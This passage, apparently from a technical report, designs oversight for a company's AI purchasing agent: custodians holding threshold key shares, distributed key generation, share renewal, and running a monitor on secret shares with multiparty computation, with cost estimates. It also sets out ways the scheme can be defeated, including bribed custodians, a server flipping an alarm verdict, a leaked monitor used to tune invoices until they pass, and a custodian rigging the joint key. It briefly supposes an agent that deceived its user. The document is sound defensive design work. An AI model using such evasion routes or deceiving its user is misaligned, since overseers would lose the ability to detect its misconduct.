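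The purchasing company can't assume that a custodian is safe just because the custodian can't currently read or log certain data. AN.ON kept no records until an order led it to start, and the technical capability notice to Apple covered some data for which Apple had no key. Such a notice probably couldn't apply to an AI evaluator or an industry regulator, since neither is a communications company. Choosing different kinds of organisation as custodians therefore gives some protection, even if they are all in one country.

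### What a regulator brings to the arrangement

A regulator has a public duty and no investment in an AI developer, and the developer can't pressure it by threatening to stop paying. Its officials often face criminal penalties for leaking confidential information. This makes it a good counterweight to a cloud provider and an evaluator that depend on business from the AI industry.

A regulator's independence depends on how much control the government has over it. A minister who appoints its head or sets its budget can pressure it without issuing an order. The regulator may also lack staff who understand what they are decrypting. If its officials approve every request with the right form, it adds little that a second machine would not, and the same would have been true of the Clipper agencies.

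The regulator may itself become the coercer. It might want to open reports for an investigation unrelated to invoices, or to find out whether an agent has reported a failure in the regulator's own inspections. Its one share of three shouldn't be enough to do either. But if the regulator can legally demand records from the evaluator, it can combine the evaluator's share with its own and open reports under the 2-of-3 rule without the company's consent. An auditor should therefore count a regulator and every custodian it can compel as one custodian.

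The purchasing company could choose from several kinds of public body:

| Body | Who can direct it | Whom it can compel | Main difficulty as a custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Developers of general-purpose AI models | It has a direct interest in reports about those models |
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | Nobody | Ministers can change its task |
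| Data protection authority in the EU | Nobody, since EU law requires full independence | Organisations that process personal data, including the company | It may have to investigate the arrangement it belongs to |
| Court | Nobody in the executive branch | Parties and witnesses in its cases | It may have to rule on its own decision to open a report |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, seems better suited to being an overseer than a custodian. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not include holding key shares for private companies. EU bodies can act only within the powers that the law gives them, so the office would probably need a new legal basis to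 do that. If an agent reported that it had deceived its user, the office, as the developer's supervisor, might well want to read the report.

The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists who test advanced models, but it depends on developers' cooperation for access and has no power to compel anyone. It belongs to the government's science department and has no statute of its own, so ministers could end its role as custodian without asking Parliament. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a stronger focus on national security. The institute and the Home Office also answer to the same cabinet, and critics of Clipper objected to a similar link between its two agencies. A company that wants a British government body as a custodian should choose only one.

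Courts are more independent, and an earlier design for publishing statistics on secret surveillance gave shares to twelve US appeals courts. That task suits them because the judges only have to help add up numbers. Ruling every week on requests to open an AI agent's log would be a very different job. If the supplier challenged an opening, the court that had approved it might have to recuse itself.

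### Custodians in different countries

AN.ON's commercial successor, JonDonym, responded to national orders by spreading its servers across countries. According to JAP's website, each paid chain used mixes and operators in at least two countries, so that no single country's data retention law could make all its mixes keep records. JAP's *JonDonym certificates and their meaning* adds that nobody could identify a user unless all the operators in her chain cooperated.

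The same approach would help protect the purchasing company from a raid like the one in August 2003. Police with a local warrant could take the share in their own country, but they would need help from abroad to get a second one. A foreign authority might refuse, for instance because the alleged conduct isn't a crime there, and the company would have time to object.

Suitable operators may be hard to find. In *ANONdroid* (2012), an exchange on the mailing list of the anonymity network Tor, one participant counted five countries and eleven operators on the JonDonym website, whereas Tor had thousands of relays. The company would need only three custodians, but each would have to pass the checks on ownership, hosting, code and accounts.

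Foreign investigators can also ask the local authorities to approach a custodian for them. The *First transparency report* of Applied Privacy, an Austrian organisation that runs Tor servers, lists five requests from Austria, three of which Austrian authorities had passed on from abroad. The organisation kept no data, so it had nothing to hand over, but a custodian would have a share.

How long a border delays access to data depends on the legal route. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send certain orders for stored data directly to communication and hosting providers in another. An older procedure, the European Investigation Order, goes through the other country's authorities and can reach any organisation there. Elsewhere, investigators mostly rely on mutual legal assistance treaties. In 2013, a US presidential review group estimated how long the United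 States took to answer foreign requests.

| Route | Who has to respond | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a local court | A custodian in the same country | Four days from the first call in the AN.ON case |
| EU production order | Communication and hosting providers elsewhere in the EU | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency |
| European Investigation Order | Any organisation in most other EU countries | Up to about four months |
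| Mutual legal assistance | Any organisation in a treaty country | About ten months on average for requests to the United States |

Three custodians in Germany, France and the Netherlands are therefore much less separate than their locations suggest. The United Kingdom and Australia also each have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, which lets investigators in serious criminal cases send orders directly to providers in the other country.

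Adding custodians in more countries can make compulsion easier if the threshold stays the same. Suppose three custodians in three countries hold one share each, any two shares are enough, and police have already seized the share at home. If a request to each of the other two countries has an even chance of success, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent. With five custodians in five countries and the same threshold, the police can try four countries, and the chance rises to about 94 percent. If the company kept three custodians but required all three shares, both foreign requests would have to succeed, and the chance would be 25 percent.

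A supplier could also pose as a foreign investigator and ask a custodian for its share. Applied Privacy found it hard to tell whether an email came from a real police force, though this mattered little because it had no data. Custodians should therefore accept foreign demands only through their own country's authorities, unless the law requires them to deal with a foreign authority directly, and should confirm every demand by calling a number they have found themselves.

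Spreading custodians across countries also delays the company when it needs to open entries itself, mainly because of working hours and legal checks. If the German regulator needs an evaluator in California to open an entry, and both offices work from nine to five, a request sent from Frankfurt in the morning will wait until at least six in the evening, after the regulator's office has closed. The evaluator's lawyers may also want to check whether opening the entry would break local law, and the regulator's lawyers may want to check whether the personal data in it is allowed to leave the EU.

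The company could have the custodians settle the common cases in advance and pay for staff on call in emergencies. A second custodian in Germany would make openings even faster, but one German court could then order both German custodians to hand over their shares.

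## Setting the threshold and creating the shared key

A higher threshold makes a report harder to steal but easier to lose. If all three of the purchasing company's custodians must help open a report, the supplier needs all three as accomplices to read it. But if one custodian goes bankrupt, accidentally deletes its key share or refuses to help, the audit office can't read the report.

The comparison of the two risks uses the earlier figure of a 5 percent chance per year that someone copies a custodian's share, adds a 2 percent chance that the custodian loses it, and assumes that all these events are independent. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chance that someone copies at least two shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, which gives the earlier result of about 0.7 percent. The table shows the results for several thresholds, and adds the case of a 1 percent chance that a common cause exposes every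 share at once. The inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| Rule | Theft of enough shares | Theft, with the common cause | Loss of too many shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 0.0005% |

Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 raises the risk of theft by about 0.7 percentage points and lowers the risk of loss by almost 5.8 points. With these inputs, the company should require all three custodians only if a disclosure would hurt it at least eight times as much as a loss. With the common cause included, the risk of theft stays at about 1 percent even with seven custodians.

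The last column covers only accidental losses, not those that the supplier arranges. Reading a report takes t of the n custodians, so the supplier can block it by winning over n − t + 1 of them. That is one custodian under a 3-of-3 rule, two under 2-of-3, and three under 3-of-5. A bribed custodian doesn't have to refuse openly, because it can say that it lost its key.

### An election that cryptographers could not count

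The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, had to discard an election in 2025 because one key was lost. It had planned a month of online voting to fill seven posts, using Helios, a system that encrypts the ballots (IACR, 2025). The three members of the election committee served as trustees, as election researchers call custodians, and Helios needed all three keys to decrypt the result. This was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding, according to the association's notice, which Gutmann (2025) copied to a mailing list in *When your security is too secure*. One trustee then irretrievably lost his key through what the association called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

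The association started a new election at once. According to heise online's *WTF*, the trustee who had lost the key resigned, and the association lowered the requirement to two keys out of three and introduced a fixed procedure for handling them. Readers commenting on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, pointed out that any two trustees can now decrypt without the third, which the old rule was supposed to prevent. One reader suggested a 3-of-5 rule, which withstands two colluding trustees or two lost keys but would have required the association to find two more trustees.

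Its members could vote again, but the purchasing company might not get a second report, especially if someone had since changed the agent's instructions.

A lower threshold doesn't help if the same event destroys every share. In March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. A government spokesman said in Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) that officials had tried three USB sticks with the correct code and none worked. Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) infers from the system's documentation that the sticks held the passwords behind the electoral board's decryption key, and suggests that someone entered the wrong PIN until the sticks erased themselves. A security expert in SRF's *E-Voting-Panne* suggests that somebody may simply have forgotten an expiry date. Prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected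 electoral fraud.

Either explanation would be a common cause, because one person could reach all the sticks or one setting applied to all of them. If the purchasing company had a 1 percent chance of such an event each year, its yearly risk of loss would be about 1 percent under both the 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules.

### Making a key that nobody has held

The custodians also need a key to share. If the company generates the key and hands out the pieces, whoever runs the computer that generates it can keep a copy of the whole key. With distributed key generation, the custodians create the key together and no one ever holds all of it. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, 2024) describes the methods that election systems use.

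In the one-round method, every custodian picks a secret key and publishes the matching public key. Using the small numbers from the earlier ElGamal example and working modulo 23, the cloud provider picks 4 and publishes 2⁴ = 16, the evaluator picks 5 and publishes 2⁵ = 9, and the regulator picks 8 and publishes 2⁸ = 3. Anyone can multiply these to get the joint public key, 16 × 9 × 3 = 18. The matching secret key is 4 + 5 + 8 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. This is the same key pair as before, but nobody computes the joint secret key. To open an entry, each custodian applies its own secret key and the audit office multiplies the results.

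This takes about a dozen lines of code, which a knowledgeable trustee can read during the ceremony. Helios uses this method, which in its basic form always needs every key. Benaloh and colleagues mention a simple fix for three trustees around a table, in which each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Everyone then holds two of the three keys, so any two people have the full set.

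Copying keys becomes unwieldy with more custodians. Most threshold systems instead follow a design by Pedersen, in which each custodian also splits its own secret with Shamir's method. For a threshold of two, the provider hides its secret, 4, in the line 4 + x, the evaluator uses 5 + 4x, and the regulator uses 8 + 9x. Each custodian keeps one point on its line and sends a different one to each of the others over a private channel. Each then adds up the points it holds, modulo 11.

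| | Provider holds | Evaluator holds | Regulator holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the provider's line | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| From the evaluator's line | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| From the regulator's line | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum, the key share | 9 | 1 | 4 |

These sums are the shares of the key 6 from the earlier threshold decryption example, and any two of them are enough to open an entry.

To catch false points, each custodian also publishes check values, which are 2 raised to each number in its line. The provider publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹ = 2. The evaluator received a 6 from the provider, so it computes 2⁶ = 18 and checks that 16 × 2² is also 18. Check values were dangerous for a report because someone could try its few possible contents, but a key of realistic size is a random number with too many possible values to try. However, anyone can use the published values to test a custodian's final share, so the supplier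 can confirm that a share is genuine before paying for it.

### The custodian who publishes last

Both methods need another safeguard, because a custodian who waits for the others can choose the joint key. Suppose the regulator wants the joint secret key to be 7, which gives the public key 2⁷ = 13. In the one-round method, it waits until the others have published 16 and 9, then publishes 13 ÷ (16 × 9) = 6 as its own public key. The joint public key is then 16 × 9 × 6 = 13, so the regulator can open everything alone.

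The regulator doesn't know the secret key for the 6 it published, because that key depends on the other two custodians' secrets. The remedy is to make every custodian prove that it knows the secret key behind its public key, which the regulator could not do. The proof is the same type as the one on TRIP's paper credentials.

In Pedersen's method, the checks on the points can replace this proof, but only if enough honest custodians perform them. Under a 2-of-3 rule with one cheat, the two honest custodians check two points, which determine the whole line, but under a 3-of-3 rule with two cheats, only one honest custodian is left to check a point. Benaloh and colleagues show how the attack works in that case.

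Suppose the provider is honest and the evaluator keeps quiet about the fraud. A threshold of three needs a curve with three coefficients, so the regulator must publish three check values. It publishes 6 as the first, as before, and sends the provider an invented point, 5. It picks any number as the second check value, say 8, and calculates that the third must be 16. Modulo 23, the provider finds that 2⁵ and 6 × 8 × 16 both equal 9, so it accepts, and the regulator again has the entire key.

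A company would choose a 3-of-3 rule to withstand two dishonest custodians, so this flaw would defeat the rule's purpose. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published security proof for Pedersen's method did not account for it. Belenios, an online voting system, cites that proof but is safe because it also requires each trustee to prove knowledge of its final share. Benaloh and colleagues prove that this requirement is enough for any threshold. ElectionGuard, a toolkit for verifiable elections, instead requires a proof of knowledge for every check value. The custodians can also add an opening round in which everyone commits to their check values before anyone reveals them.

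Whoever configures the company's gateway could install a different key, which would make the shared key useless however well it was generated. The custodians should therefore compare the gateway's key with their own record at the start and after every update.

### Trustees who press the button

Benaloh and colleagues doubt that trustees in real elections do much checking. They looked at key creation in several elections and found that an authority usually supplied the trustees with hardware, software and experts. In their account, trustees seldom exercise independent judgement and mostly press the buttons they are told to. The authority could supply a program that leaks every key, or ask for a few extra decryptions, and probably nobody would notice.

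In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens acted as trustees in 2022, using devices with software already installed. Each device required its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives holding copies of the keys. The Belgian university UCLouvain took more precautions. Its trustees used laptops without hard disks or network connections and started them from CDs, which the organisers later destroyed. Outside experts supervised the process, and the trustees kept control of their own keys. Swiss Post generates four keys on machines with four different operating systems, but the teams that run them all seem to work for Swiss Post.

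Election organisers also have a reason to keep copies of the keys. If a volunteer loses a key and the votes can't be counted, the public will blame the organiser and the software company more than the volunteer. An organiser might therefore keep copies of every key without wanting to read the votes. The purchasing company may be tempted to do the same after its first scare over a lost share, especially under a 3-of-3 rule. Choosing from the start a threshold that tolerates one lost share is safer than relying on an administrator's private backup.

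Benaloh and colleagues would prefer trustees who understand the task and bring their own equipment, but they don't expect this to become common soon. They propose relying more on attested hardware. Several enclaves or hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for storing keys) would run published trustee software, generate the key jointly, and log every decryption. An administrator would coordinate the devices and would have to publish their signed records, including a final confirmation that the devices had erased their key shares. Observers could then check which decryptions took place, if enough of the devices worked as advertised. The scheme would use several devices mainly to survive a breakdown.

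Hardware security modules are expensive and hard to operate. Enclaves are cheaper, but they lose their memory when they restart, as Signal's do. Saving that memory elsewhere lets an attacker restore an old copy and use a key without leaving a record.

The proposed enclaves also decrypt whatever the administrator submits, because they cannot check whether a request is proper. The published record reveals an improper decryption only after it has happened. For AI oversight, combining the two approaches seems better. A device would hold each share and log its use, and a person at the custodian would have to approve each request under the company's rule before the device responded.

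### Requiring different groups

A threshold treats all custodians alike, even when some of them are likely to fail together. Most protocols for multiparty computation assume that an attacker can corrupt up to a fixed fraction of the parties, according to *Communication-Efficient MPC for General Adversary Structures* (Lampkins and Ostrovsky, 2013). In 1997 Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer replaced the fraction with a list of the groups that an attacker might control, which they called an adversary structure. An ordinary threshold corresponds to a list of every group below a certain size.

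For example, the company might have five custodians. Two are cloud providers that have invested in the agent's developer, and the third is a German evaluator that the developer pays. The other two, a German regulator and a Swiss university, have no ties to the developer. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the three custodians with ties to the developer could open a report on their own. The company could also require that the three custodians who open a report come from more than one ownership group and more than one country. Any three of these five come from at least two countries, so the added requirement would block only the combination of the three with ties to the developer.

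The company can implement this rule with standard secret sharing. It splits the key into two random numbers that add up to it, then divides the first number into five shares, any three of which can recover that number. The regulator and the university each get a copy of the second number. Distributed generation can produce both numbers, so nobody has to know the whole key.

Another rule would let any two custodians open a report unless both have ties to the developer or both are in the same country. The next table compares the rules using the same illustrative rates as before. The common cause here has a 1 percent chance of exposing the shares of all three of the developer's partners at once.

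| Rule for five custodians | Theft, independent | Theft, with the common cause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.008% |
| Any three from more than one ownership group and country | 0.10% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Any two that share neither ties to the developer nor a country | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.04% |

Excluding one combination of custodians cuts the risk of theft from 1.1 to 0.2 percent. Adding custodians, as in the first table, could not achieve this. The third rule is more vulnerable to theft because two stolen shares often suffice.

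The third rule does have one advantage, which follows from a theorem by Hirt and Maurer. *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* proves that perfectly secure computation against semi-honest parties is possible only if no two groups on the list together include everyone, and against malicious parties only if no three do. A similar limit applies to a stored key. If two listed groups together include everyone and one withholds its shares, only the other group is left, and the rule is supposed to stop that group from opening anything.

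The second rule runs into this limit. It protects reports from the developer's three partners and also from any two custodians, and together these groups can include all five custodians. If the three partners refuse to cooperate, the regulator and the university can't open a report under the second rule, but they can under the third. The second rule seems better for reports about padded invoices, since the partners have little reason to refuse. For reports about the developer's own model, the company may prefer the third rule and accept a higher risk of theft.

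Long lists require a lot of computation. According to Hirt (2016), in *Compact Adversary Structures*, the work in threshold protocols grows moderately with the number of parties, but in protocols for general lists it can grow exponentially because the natural lists are exponentially long. Five custodians form only 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, but twenty would form more than a million.

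### Renewing shares and replacing a custodian

The risk of theft accumulates over the years. A supplier that copies the provider's share this year can copy the regulator's three years later and combine the two. The custodians can prevent this by renewing their shares without changing the key.

To refresh their shares, each custodian draws a random line that starts at zero and sends the others their points on it. Each custodian then adds its points on all the lines to its existing share. Suppose the lines add up to 4x. The provider's share changes from 9 to 9 + 4 = 13, or 2 modulo 11, the evaluator's from 1 to 9, and the regulator's from 4 to 5. The new shares lie on 6 + 7x, which still starts at the key, 6, so the public key remains 18. If the supplier combines the provider's old 9 with the evaluator's new 9, it gets a flat line that starts at 9 instead of 6, and therefore the wrong key.

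Under the 2-of-3 rule and with the same 5 percent yearly risk, the supplier has about a 13 percent chance of collecting two matching shares over five years if the custodians never renew them. Yearly renewal reduces this to 3.6 percent and monthly renewal to 0.3 percent. These figures assume that an intruder has to break in again after each renewal and that the custodians erase their old shares, including backups, because a remaining backup would give the supplier another chance to complete an old pair. Renewal doesn't help against a dishonest custodian that sells every new share, or against a common cause that exposes all the current shares at once.

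Custodians in different countries may not receive every message on time, and an attacker can deliberately delay messages. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, provides a renewal protocol that tolerates some of these attacks and works on networks that don't guarantee when messages will arrive.

The custodians can use the same technique to replace a custodian, for instance if a cloud company buys the evaluator. The provider and the regulator renew their shares without the evaluator, so its old share no longer works with theirs. They then jointly calculate a point on the new line for the evaluator's successor. Each sends the successor a masked part of the answer. The masks cancel out when the successor adds the parts, so it learns only its own share.

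Until the successor joins, the company effectively has a 2-of-2 rule, so if it lost another custodian, it couldn't open anything. It should therefore choose a reserve custodian in advance. It also shouldn't let one administrator decide who has failed, because that person could remove custodians until too few remained.

### Rehearsing an opening

Basel's officials discovered the problem with their USB sticks on 5 March, three days before the vote, during what they called a preparatory step. By then voters had submitted ballots electronically, and the canton told at least one of them that it was too late to vote another way. The purchasing company should test its arrangement before the gateway encrypts the first real entry, while the custodians can still generate a new key if the test fails.

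For the test, the gateway encrypts a harmless entry and each custodian applies its share. The check values from key generation let the audit office verify each custodian's contribution separately, so it doesn't need to try every combination. The custodians should use the same machines and staff as they would for a real opening. They should also test their backups, ideally at different times and with different people in charge, so that one mistake can't destroy all of them.

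Regular tests also reduce the risk of losing the key, because the other custodians can replace a missing share while enough shares remain. With the same 2 percent yearly loss rate, a 2-of-3 arrangement has a 0.12 percent chance per year of losing two shares. If the custodians test every month and replace any lost share immediately, the chance falls to about 0.01 percent.

The company can use some rehearsals to test the custodians' judgement as well as the equipment. It could slip in a request that breaks the rule for openings, such as one not based on a valid complaint or random draw. A custodian that approves this request would probably approve the supplier's too.

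## Running the monitor on shares and what it costs

If no single organisation may read the purchasing agent's negotiations, the custodians can run the monitor on shares of that data. The company's gateway splits each email, order and payment into shares and sends one to each custodian. The custodians compute the verdict together and send their shares of it to the audit office, which alone learns whether the monitor raised an alarm. A language model that takes milliseconds on one machine can take seconds or minutes when several organisations run it on shares.

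### Multiplying numbers that nobody sees

A monitor might multiply an invoice's quantity by the unit price and compare the result with the amount billed. Suppose the price is 4 and the quantity is 2, and the gateway splits them into shares using the lines 4 + 5x and 2 + 3x, again modulo 11.

| | Provider | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the price, 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Share of the quantity, 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
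| Sum of the two shares | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Product of the two shares | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The sums are valid shares of 6 because they lie on the line 6 + 8x. The products are harder to use because multiplying two lines gives a curve, here 8 + 4x². Its value at x = 0 is the right answer, 8, but it takes three points to determine the curve instead of two. After one more multiplication, even three custodians wouldn't have enough points.

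To return to a straight line, each custodian treats its product as a new secret, splits it along a new random line and sends the other custodians their points.

| | Provider holds | Evaluator holds | Regulator holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the provider's line, 1 + 2x | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| From the evaluator's line, 2 + 6x | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| From the regulator's line, 0 + 4x | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| New share of the product | 0 | 3 | 6 |

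To get the bottom row, each custodian takes three times the first number in its column, subtracts three times the second and adds the third. The regulator, for example, computes 21 − 27 + 1 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The new shares lie on the line 8 + 3x, so any two custodians could open the product, but none has learned it.

Each custodian had to wait for the others' numbers before continuing, an exchange called a round. The custodians can add up a thousand products before they exchange anything, so the whole sum takes one round and no more messages than a single product. Multiplications that don't depend on each other's results can also share a round.

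The custodians can multiply by a number they all know without exchanging messages, because each multiplies its own share. Most of a language model's computation is multiplication by fixed numbers called weights, so the custodians send far fewer messages if each has a copy of the weights. But then a single custodian could leak the monitor to the supplier, which could test revised invoices on it until they pass. The company could split the weights into shares too, but the custodians would then have to exchange more messages.

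Many of the fastest systems use two computing servers and a dealer, which supplies random numbers in advance. To help the servers multiply a price of 4 by a quantity of 2, the dealer might give them shares of 3, of 7, and of their product, which is 10 modulo 11. The servers subtract their shares of 3 from their shares of the price, and their shares of 7 from their shares of the quantity, then reveal the differences, 1 and 6. The product is then 10 + 1 × 7 + 6 × 3 + 1 × 6 = 41, which is 8 modulo 11. Both servers know the 1 and the 6, so each can work out its share of this sum alone.

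The dealer never sees the invoice, but it knows the 3, so if either server sent it the 1, it could add the two and get the price. The purchasing company could make the regulator the dealer and have the cloud provider and the evaluator run the two servers. As in the 2-of-3 arrangement, any two of the three could then collude to read the agent's activity, but the monitor would stop if either server failed. The company would also have to trust the regulator to deal honestly. If the regulator replaced the 10 with a 0, the product would come out as 9, and neither server would detect the error.

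### Comparisons, softmax and rounding

A language model also has to compare numbers, for example to find out whether a value is negative. Pentyala, Golob and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction*, show why this is difficult with an example modulo 256, in which numbers from 128 upwards stand for negative ones. If one server holds 201 and the other holds 60, the sum is 261, which wraps around to 5. If the other holds 50 instead, the sum is 251, which stands for −5. The first server holds 201 either way, so it can't determine the sign alone. Working out the sign bit by bit takes about 64 rounds for the 64-bit numbers that such systems normally use.

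A dealer can shorten this. It picks a random mask, writes a table that gives the right answer for every possible masked value, and splits the table into two shares that each look random, one for each server. The servers then reveal only the secret plus the mask. Each server looks up that masked value in its share of the table and gets a share of the answer without sending another message. A table for 64-bit numbers would be too long to store, so real systems use function secret sharing, which replaces each share of the table with a short key from which the server can compute any entry.

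The servers can use each mask only once. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) explain in *FuseFSS* that if two secrets had the same mask, the difference between the revealed values would equal the difference between the secrets. The dealer therefore has to supply new keys for every operation in every run.

Many parts of a language model require comparisons. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes attention scores for how relevant one token is to another. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The servers compute softmax by finding the largest score, subtracting it from all the others, taking exponentials, adding them up and dividing. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven stages of pairwise comparisons, each halving the number of candidates. The servers can't compute exponentials or division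 with additions and multiplications alone, so they approximate each function with several simple curves and use further comparisons to choose the right one.

The activation functions between layers cause the same difficulty. Decimal numbers add more work, because the servers store them as whole numbers. With 16 binary places, 1.5 becomes 1.5 × 2¹⁶ = 98,304. Multiplying two such numbers doubles the number of binary places, so the servers have to cut the result back to 16.

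Ma and colleagues timed BERT-base, a small model from 2018 that reads text but doesn't write it. In SIGMA, a two-server system from 2024, functions of this kind took 56 percent of the running time. Ma and colleagues' own system, FuseFSS, reduces each such function to one batch of comparisons and one table lookup. It cut the time for softmax from 356 to 160 milliseconds, about half of which went to finding the largest score.

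### Rounds, bytes and computation

Pentyala and colleagues estimate the time for a run with a simple formula:

time ≈ rounds × network delay + bytes ÷ bandwidth + computation

The delay here is the time it takes to send a message to another custodian and get a reply. A model with 32 layers that needs 50 rounds per layer goes through 1,600 rounds for each text it processes. If the delay is 60 milliseconds, the custodians wait 96 seconds for messages, however fast their machines are. If it is 0.5 milliseconds, which is typical within one building, the wait is 0.8 seconds.

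Fifty rounds per layer may be optimistic. Ma and colleagues project how long FuseFSS would take on slower networks, and their figures for BERT-base imply about 1,100 rounds, or 93 in each of its 12 layers. They expect a text of 128 tokens to take 3.4 seconds with a 0.5-millisecond delay, and 9.9 seconds with a 4-millisecond delay and less bandwidth. With a 60-millisecond delay, the formula gives about 72 seconds, including 67 seconds of waiting. The delay between a regulator in Frankfurt and an evaluator in California is closer to 150 milliseconds.

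The number of rounds also depends on whether the monitor reads or writes. A language model reads all the tokens in a log in one pass, so a long log needs only slightly more rounds than a short one, but it needs a new pass for every token it writes. A monitor that returns one word takes one pass, or 96 seconds in the 60-millisecond example. Writing a 200-token explanation before the verdict would take more than five hours.

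The company should therefore choose a monitor that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, even if this makes it somewhat less accurate. Limiting the verdict to "alarm" or "no alarm" also reduces the computation, because it takes only one comparison, while picking the most likely of the 32,000 tokens that a model such as Meta's LLaMA-7B can write takes fifteen rounds of pairwise comparisons.

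A longer log still requires more data and computation, partly because softmax works on a score for every pair of tokens. When Ma and colleagues gave BERT-base 512 tokens instead of 128, the data each server sent rose from 0.9 to 6.3 gigabytes and the running time rose from 1.1 to 5.3 seconds. The company could cut that data by more than 40 percent by checking the log in four pieces of 128 tokens, but the monitor might then receive a padded invoice without the order it should match.

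### From five minutes to nine seconds

In 2023, the PUMA system ran LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, on shares held by three computers and took about five minutes to produce one token. SIGMA and FuseFSS are much faster because they use GPUs, the processors companies normally use to run AI models, and because a dealer prepares the keys.

| System | Model and task | Parties and security | Network in the test | Time |
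|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | LLaMA-7B, writing one token | Three, semi-honest, no dealer | Local | About 5 minutes |
| SIGMA (2024), rerun by Ma and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, one pass over 64 tokens | Two, semi-honest, trusted dealer | Very fast link | 10.9 seconds |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B, one pass over 64 tokens | Two, semi-honest, trusted dealer | Very fast link | 8.9 seconds |
| Pentyala and colleagues (2026) | Small model that scores drugs | Two, semi-honest, trusted dealer | Two GPU workstations | Under 10 milliseconds, averaged over batches |

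One of the GPUs in the FuseFSS test would take roughly 10 milliseconds to process 64 tokens in plaintext, mostly to read 14 gigabytes of weights from memory. By this estimate, FuseFSS was about 900 times slower than running the model in plaintext, and PUMA was about 30,000 times slower, though PUMA didn't use GPUs. On a set of standard tests with smaller models, FuseFSS scored within 0.6 percentage points of the plaintext versions.

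The 8.9 seconds don't include the dealer's work. For each pass over 64 tokens, the dealer spends about 5 seconds generating 134 gigabytes of keys, which the servers can use only once. Sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 107 seconds, twelve times as long as the pass. The dealer can generate and send the keys overnight, since they don't depend on the agent's activity, but the servers must then store them.

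The test network was also faster than most custodians could expect. For BERT-base, each server sent its 0.9 gigabytes in about 0.13 seconds, or more than 50 gigabits per second.

Two servers seem to take far longer without a dealer. Ma and colleagues tested two systems without one, BOLT and BumbleBee, and each took about five minutes to process 128 tokens with a BERT model. They caution against a direct comparison because these systems use different methods and ran without GPUs.

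The drug-scoring system shows the benefit of adapting the model to the protocol. It won a 2026 competition in which the drug was secret but the model's weights and the protein the drug might bind to were public. Pentyala and colleagues put most of the model's capacity into the part that processes the protein, which each server can run in plaintext. They kept the part that processes the drug small and gave it few comparisons. Their model is less than a quarter of the size of the competition's reference model and at least as accurate, and running it on shares changed its accuracy by at most 0.02 percent. A company could design its monitor similarly, with a large part that processes the purchasing rules in plaintext and a small part that processes the agent's messages on shares.

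All the systems in the table assume semi-honest custodians, which is unsafe when a supplier is offering bribes. As with a false share of a report, either of two servers can turn a 1, for "alarm", into a 0 by subtracting 1 from its share. The server can't see which verdicts are alarms, and subtracting 1 from a 0 would give the audit office an impossible value. But the supplier knows when its padded invoice is due and can tell the server which verdict to change. SHARK (2025) extends this family of protocols to protect against malicious servers, while Ma and colleagues leave such protection to later work. A company that can't afford this protection could have a second pair of custodians repeat a random selection of the checks and compare the verdicts.

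The choice of monitor is limited as well. FuseFSS's largest tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights and 64 tokens of text, or about 50 words. Models of this size are much weaker than the ones companies now use as agents, and they may miss an irregular deal that a capable agent has described in harmless terms. To use a stronger commercial model, the custodians would need its developer to provide the weights, or shares of them. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider.

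### The purchasing company's daily bill

Suppose the purchasing agent takes 300 actions a day that need checking, and the gateway condenses each into a short record. The table applies FuseFSS's measured times to this workload. Its costs are based on assumed prices of $2 an hour to rent a GPU and $0.08 per gigabyte to move data out of a cloud, though actual prices vary.

| | BERT-base, 128 tokens per record | LLaMA-7B, 64 tokens per record |
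|---|---|---|
| Running time per day | 6 minutes | 45 minutes |
| GPU rental, including key generation | $0.60 | $4 |
| Keys per day | 4.1 terabytes | 40 terabytes |
| Cost of moving the keys | $330 | $3,200 |

Computation is a tiny part of the cost. In plaintext, LLaMA-7B could check all 300 records for less than a cent, and the 900-fold slowdown raises that to a few dollars. Moving the keys costs hundreds of times as much, and the servers' messages to each other would add about $40 a day for BERT-base. The company would save most of this money by putting the dealer's machine in the same building as the servers, or by using a protocol for three custodians that doesn't need a dealer.

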